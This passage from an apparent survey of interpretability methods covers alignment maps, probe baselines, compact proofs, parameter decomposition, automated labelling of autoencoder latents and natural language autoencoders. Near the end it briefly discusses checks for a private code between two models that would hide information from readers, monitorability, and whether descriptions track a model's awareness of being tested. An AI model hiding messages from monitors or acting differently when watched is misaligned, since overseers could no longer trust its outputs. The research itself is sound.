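To see whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks, with three layers of 16 neurons, on the equality task. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that selected individual neurons, a linear map, and a flexible non-linear map consisting of a reversible neural network.

With the non-linear map, the pair-by-pair algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly. With linear maps, it matched the first layers well but the third layer much less well, which might suggest that the network has finished comparing the pairs by then. The non-linear map also reached over 80 percent accuracy on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

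A second task was to decide whether at least one of two statements was true: "the first and second pairs both match" and "the second and third pairs both match". One algorithm checks each statement separately. Another checks that the second pair matches and that at least one of the others does, which always gives the same answer. Linear maps fitted the two algorithms differently, but the non-linear map fitted both almost perfectly at nearly every layer, so its fit could not help decide between them.

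However, no map worked for the algorithm that copies $a$. Accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues think that their reversible networks were too small to find it. Maps used in practice are therefore less powerful than those in the theorem, and failing to find a map is weak evidence that a network doesn't use an algorithm.

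The language task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks which of the two names appears again and predicts the other. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping half of the variables at the middle layer. With a non-linear map, models of every size reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy while their weights were still random. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training.

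As the largest model trained, simpler maps from the network to the explanation became sufficient for a good match. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. The complexity of the map needed for a good match is therefore more informative about the model than the accuracy of the match.

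A stricter test also distinguished random networks from trained ones. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random network. For the trained network, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map was fairly accurate. The map for the random network had apparently learned facts about particular names. This check is easy to run and makes a high score much more convincing, although it rules out only maps that depend on the names.

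### Restricting the map to rotations

One reply is to use only linear maps. A rotation of a 16-number activation has only 120 adjustable numbers, so it can't store separate answers for a million swaps. But this restriction assumes that the network encodes each variable linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite two studies that suggest otherwise. In a 2021 study by Jennifer White and colleagues, non-linear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found non-linear representations in recurrent networks trained on sequences.

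Other examples are less of a problem for linear maps. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A rotation can isolate the plane containing the circle, which lets a researcher swap one day for another. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn accept such multidimensional features as linear. The difficulty arises if two variables share the plane. Suppose the angle around the circle encoded the day and the distance from the center encoded the hour. Separating angle from distance would require a non-linear map, so a researcher using only linear maps could not swap the day alone.

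Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even they may learn part of the task themselves. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can change the output through a parallel pathway instead of through the variable it was meant to change. Other researchers dispute how serious this problem is.

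Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear view because linear maps became more successful as the largest model got better at the task, but they admit they can't justify this intuition formally. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

### Charging a probe for what it learns

Researchers had a similar debate about probes a few years earlier. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe predicts well, the activations may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned parts of speech from its training labels. For example, it could memorize that the activation for "walk" is usually labeled "verb".

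Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a random baseline. A control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and labels the whole text accordingly. "Walk" might become an adverb wherever it occurs. No language model has any reason to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

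$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes and about as accurate at identifying parts of speech. A linear probe's success is therefore better evidence about the activations than a small neural network's.

Selectivity scores from control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the classifier with a learned prompt to the language model. This prompt correctly predicted 94.28 percent of the real labels and 74.48 percent of the random ones, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One explanation is that activations also represent which word they belong to, which makes a random label for each word much easier to learn. If so, accuracy on the control task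 depends partly on the network, and selectivity does not isolate what the probe contributes.

Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. When the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, all 50 probes in the main analysis did worse than with the real labels, which shows that they had learned something besides position.

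Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the probe's contribution in bits. In the online version of their method, a sender transmits the labels one at a time to someone who already has the activations. Before each label, both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next one. If $x_t$ is an activation, $y_t$ its label and $\theta_{t-1}$ the probe after $t-1$ labels, the total length is

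$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a probe predicts 1,000 yes-or-no labels. With one network's activations, it guesses the first 50 labels, at 1 bit each, and then gives each correct label a probability of 99 percent, which takes about 14 more bits, for a total of 64. With another network's activations, it guesses the first 500 labels before it reaches 99 percent, and the total is 500 + 7 = 507 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed many more labels to get there. Another version of the method adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to correct its predictions.

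Voita and Titov found that evaluating probes by description length gave more stable and informative results than evaluating them by accuracy. *EigenNoise* (2022) uses the method for the same reason, noting that random representations can seem as good as trained ones when researchers compare only accuracy.

The same kind of code would probably also show how complex the maps for random networks are. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the smallest random Pythia model, the error was still on a plateau after 4,000 steps, and by then training had used each of the one million example swaps once. The error fell suddenly after 6,000 steps, well into the second pass. An online code predicts each answer before training on it, so it would have compressed the answers to those million swaps very little, even though the finished map was nearly perfect.

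Description length still doesn't count the complexity of the network, because it assumes the receiver already has the activations. It also doesn't show whether the network uses the property that the probe finds. Causal abstraction became popular partly because it tests this directly, but it brought back the problem that the translation from network to explanation can learn the task itself.

### Explanations scored by the proofs they shorten

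Compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider promising, avoid this problem. They score an explanation by the accuracy it guarantees for the network and by how little computation the guarantee takes. A network with random weights usually gives wrong answers, so no explanation of it could score highly.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 151 very small transformers. Each receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

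The models use a simple method. Their single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so in a list containing 50 and 47, 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output, almost regardless of the order of the list.

The simplest proof uses none of this explanation and runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof checks the parts of the model separately. It can assume the worst possible order, because order matters so little, and consider only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. That leaves no more than $64^3$ combinations, about 262,000. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation and avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

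| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less computation than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third needs a further 16 times less but loses another 25 points. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the drop measures how much the shorter proofs fail to account for.

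Most of the difficulty comes from small terms in the model that look like noise. In the matrix that determines attention, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. An explanation would normally mention only the main pattern, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of everything else. Suppose a model's output includes 100 leftover terms of size 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the model will almost always be right, but the sizes of the terms alone aren't enough to prove that it always will be.

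The worst case also gets worse as errors pass through more components. Even in these one-layer models, one proof guaranteed 63.3 percent accuracy with a careful limit on the leftover terms, but only about 0.0003 percent with a cruder one. This is a serious obstacle for large models, where such terms can combine across many layers.

The method counts both the translation and the remainder, but it omits two things. The first is the argument that the program's result is always a valid bound, which Gross and colleagues treat as negligible because it is much shorter than the list of weights. The second is the work of finding a good strategy, and Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. The number of operations measures work for a computer, so a short proof may still be hard for a person to follow. The method also requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give for "return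 the largest number" but not for most of what people ask language models to do.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into pieces and looks for the few pieces required to process each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version and described its aim as minimizing "mechanistic description length". Each piece was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by using much smaller pieces. According to that paper, the pieces should add up to the original weights, processing an input should require as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible.

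In 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete small language model with a method called VPD. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming activation points along the direction $v_c$ and adds that much of the direction $u_c$ to the output. $\Delta$ is what the subcomponents leave out. Any selection of subcomponents gives a set of weights that the original network could have had, whereas a transcoder replaces part of the network with a different, much wider one.

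A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, should not affect the model's output. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}.$$

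The first two terms measure how much the output changes when VPD weakens the unimportant subcomponents, either in the most harmful combination it can find or by random amounts. The importance term keeps the number of important subcomponents small, and the last term keeps $\Delta$ small.

The frequency term penalizes subcomponents that many tokens use. If $n$ tokens fully use a subcomponent, the penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This expression is about 9,970 for a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs for 500 tokens each. It totals about 8,970 for two subcomponents that do one job each, so training favors separating the jobs.

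The adversarial term prevents a trivial solution. Without it, a decomposition could contain one made-up piece for every text in the training data, each producing the right output for its own text. Every explanation would then need only one piece, as with the dictionary that has a latent for every possible text. But VPD also requires the output to stay the same when any of the unimportant pieces are present, and pieces made up for other texts would change it.

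Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, of which 28 million are in the matrices they decomposed. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after VPD training, and an average token needs 205 of them. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different selections of subcomponents, without $\Delta$. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it had the same error.

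| Subcomponents used | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An explanation with 205 subcomponents per token therefore describes a noticeably worse model. Gao and colleagues reported an equivalent share of 10 percent after replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, though the two networks differ too much for a close comparison.

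The full decomposition isn't shorter than the network. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 of them contain 15 to 38 million, compared with 28 million original weights. The description is shorter only for individual tokens, since the 205 subcomponents a token uses contain about 1 to 3 percent as many numbers as the full matrices. As with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, this description looks short only if the reader already has all the subcomponents. Specifying which 205 a token uses takes up to about 1,440 more bits.

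When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD increased the prediction error less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or active parameters. But VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer separately. With matched training objectives, VPD was no longer better in every comparison, although it was less sensitive to the choice of objective.

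The decomposition also fails under a determined search for harmful combinations, because subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant can together change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original, where 0 means no change. The harmful combination moved it by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance would be desirable, because a long enough search can always exploit small random effects in parts of the network that hardly matter. Gross and colleagues face the same problem when a proof has to assume the worst about noise. A practical decomposition only has to withstand the changes that people are likely to make, but nobody yet knows how much resistance that requires.

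The 67-million-parameter model appears to be the largest language model that anyone had fully decomposed this way by late 2026. Before that, researchers had decomposed one layer of the smallest version of GPT-2. A later case study, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reuses the same model. The LessWrong announcement of VPD, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models. A commenter there says it would probably struggle to separate circuits that are all active on every token.

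A count of 205 subcomponents leaves out the network that determines which ones matter, which is itself a transformer that takes the activations from every layer as input at once. The count also leaves out how the subcomponents interact. Suppose two of them each add 1 to the input of a neuron that responds only when its input exceeds 1.5. Neither activates the neuron alone, but together they do, and a list of active subcomponents doesn't include this interaction. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights a network uses is only a substitute for a short description of its computation. They have no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

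## Feature names and the people who read them

However researchers divide a network into pieces, they have to describe the pieces in words before most people can use them. After training, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have index numbers but no names. Someone then adds a phrase such as "harmful requests", and this description can be wrong even if every earlier step worked.

### How a language model names a latent

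In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the naming of neurons in GPT-2, and researchers now use the same approach for SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record where the latent is active.
2. Collect 12 passages around the strongest activations, 7 around weaker ones and 10 at random.
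3. Show a language model 10 of the strongest and 5 of the weaker passages, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of when the latent is active.
4. Shuffle the other 14 passages, remove the marks, and ask the language model to use the description to pick the ones that activate the latent.

Random passages rarely activate a given latent, so a judge that picked nothing would classify roughly 10 of the 14 passages correctly. With a label that fits only the strongest activations, the judge could classify 12 correctly, because only two of the test passages come from weaker activations.

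Researchers call this kind of test "detection". *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several others. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how active the latent is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label.

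### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 passages about holidays, and only the 100 that activate it most strongly are about Christmas. A language model given only the top ten will probably label the latent "Christmas". That label fits all ten examples but only 100 of the 1,000 passages.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports this pattern in real SAEs. Labels based on the strongest examples were more concise and specific, but they missed more of the weaker activations. They may therefore have been shorter partly because they left things out. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing bad labels, instead shows users five examples from each quarter of a latent's range of activation strengths.

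Weak activations are also harder to recognize without any label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used sets of five short texts, four of which activated the same latent to a similar degree. The task was to find the fifth. They tried it themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and found the odd text 65 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. When the examples came from the strongest activations, they found it 78 percent of the time. Accuracy was up to 20 percent higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest.

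What a latent represents can also change with how strongly it activates, and a label that doesn't mention strength leaves this out. In another version of the test, all five texts activated the latent, four strongly and one weakly. The language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time.

Other labels are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE latent, number 31936, that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. An automatic method had labeled it "third-person singular verbs". "Hates" is such a verb, but texts written to match the label failed to activate the latent.

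Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a similar gap without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

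The quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it. Failures may be more common than the study found, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

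Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, although *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found higher label scores in larger SAEs. *FADE* (2025) suggests that labels may fit large dictionaries worse partly because the latents are narrower, so a slightly inaccurate label is more likely to miss them altogether.

### High scores without reading the label

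The scores need to be compared with a baseline that doesn't use the labels. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their labels. Neuronpedia's software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the active token is usually in the middle. Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label. Its accuracy was 97.9 percent, weighting activating and non-activating passages equally, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that read the labels.

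Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on that reconstruction, and it still reached 96.9 percent. The language models probably weren't using the middle-token shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Still, a high fuzzing score on these passages is weak evidence that a label is good.

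Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label, a counterpart to the random-vocabulary baseline for concept models. Labels did help on passages cut at random points, where one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the latents.

Scores also depend heavily on which passages researchers draw. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw of passages accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

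Another weakness of average scores is that they usually count every latent equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most of the activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. An explanation of a typical input depends more on these latents than the average score does.

### What new terms cost a reader

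Even an accurate name may be hard to use. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding most of the others because they failed practice questions. Participants read sets of if-then rules about aliens' food preferences or medical treatments, then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing one fact would alter it. Because the aliens were invented, nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

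One experiment varied the length of the rule set, from 2 to 10 lines, and the number of items in each rule's output. Another introduced one to five new concepts, each a combination of conditions such as "hoarse and feverish". A third varied how often the facts about an alien appeared in the rules.

New concepts slowed readers the most, adding about 20 seconds to an answer, compared with about 10 seconds for greater length and at most a few seconds for repetition. Each extra concept added about 6 seconds and each extra line about 1 second, so one new concept added roughly as much time as five or six lines. This comparison is approximate because different people took part in each experiment. None of the three kinds of complexity clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

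Some rule sets gave each new concept a name and defined it once, while others wrote out its conditions inside the rules. Names made the rules shorter, but readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer, which surprised Lage and colleagues. Counting conditions per rule would make the version that took longer to use look simpler. The researchers suggest testing whether names work better when the concepts are familiar or appear many times.

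Familiar concepts take effort too when a reader has to look for them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 125 people to guess which of four scenes a model had recognized in a photograph. Some participants first marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present, and the software calculated a score for each scene from their answers. Others saw ten example photographs of each scene instead.

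| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognized | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Concepts helped people predict the model's output barely more than examples did. When participants weighed simplicity against correctness, 82 percent preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, while several existing methods used hundreds. Even 32 seems too high, since people given that many concepts missed 43 percent of the ones that appeared in the photograph.

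The same researchers questioned whether the model recognizes the concepts first. An explanation that lists "toilet" and "shower" as reasons for "bathroom" suggests that the network recognizes the objects and then infers the room. But all five of the main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The median score, where 100 percent is perfect, was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for scenes. For the bird data, it was 2.3 percent for concepts and 65.9 percent for species. The comparison may favor the scenes and species, because whole networks had learned to recognize them, while only linear classifiers had learned the concepts. Still, a network is unlikely to identify bathrooms mainly through objects it recognizes less reliably.

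### Activations translated into sentences

Natural language autoencoders can use any English description instead of labels from a list. They consist of two language models, a verbalizer that writes the description and a reconstructor that reads it, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train in two stages.

First, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. At this point the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions $z$ of each activation $a$ and receives the reward

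$$-\lVert a - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor, which keeps learning from the new descriptions. The explained variance rises to between 60 and 80 percent. A penalty for departing from the style of the first stage helps to keep the text readable, which the reward itself doesn't require.

The two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

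The researchers also tested whether editing a description changes what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

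Many individual claims in the descriptions are false. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were also more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims.

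Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four openly released autoencoders. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. For example, one text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different invented names. Some unsupported claims may be true of the model, which could be planning a word that isn't in the text yet, but that explanation doesn't apply to claims that contradict the text.

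The descriptions were still informative. A language model that read only a description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain this by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing it. If the verbalizer writes "Harry Potter" for every text about a boarding school, the reconstructor can learn that these words stand for boarding schools and return the right activation, even though most of the texts never mention Harry Potter.

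More training may make this worse. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. They slowed the increase with a different reward, but that reward doesn't measure whether claims are true either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude models.

A description can also include information from the translator that isn't in the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations drew on the translator's own processing instead of the monitored model's. A verbalizer is as large as the model it describes, so it can add more information than an SAE's encoder, which is too simple to add much.

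Claims about a model's beliefs are the hardest to check, because the text can't confirm them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or just as often. Steering the model's activations toward or away from awareness of testing also changed the descriptions as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond the same way. The experiments show that the descriptions depend on something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that it is a belief.

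### When a feature and a word only overlap

The best defense of everyday words is the same as for familiar age limits: readers already know them, unlike the new concepts in Lage and colleagues' experiments. This defense works only if the feature and the word pick out nearly the same things. Let $F$ be the set of passages that activate a latent and $W$ the set that its label fits. Two shares describe the match:

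$$\frac{|F \cap W|}{|F|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|F \cap W|}{|W|}.$$

For the holiday latent with the label "Christmas", the first share is 10 percent, and the second is 100 percent if the latent is active on every passage about Christmas. For the "Hates" latent with the label "third-person singular verbs", the first share is close to 100 percent and the second is close to zero. A reader who sees only the label will probably assume that both shares are high. A familiar label makes this mistake easier, whereas a name like "latent 31936" prompts the reader to look up what the latent responds to.

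As with absorption, the mismatch matters most when someone relies on a latent to catch every case. A latent that is active on half of harmful requests could still help a researcher find examples.

One word can also stand for different features, depending on the data researchers use to define it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labeled photographs. With the first collection, the main concepts for a hockey arena included "ice rink" and "scoreboard", while with the second they were "plaything" and "road". The researchers also used both collections to name 123 of the classifier's neurons, and 60 of them received very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

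Even when the same word appeared in both collections, it usually referred to a different direction in the network for each. For 32 shared concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.1, although each direction detected its concept well in its own collection. An explanation that uses the word "rock" therefore depends on which photographs of rocks the researchers had.

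An explanation can be short and use familiar words without matching how people would explain the same decision. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* (2025) reports that simpler explanations don't necessarily match people's own reasons for choosing a label, and that explanation methods can produce simple explanations even for inputs that people find hard to label.
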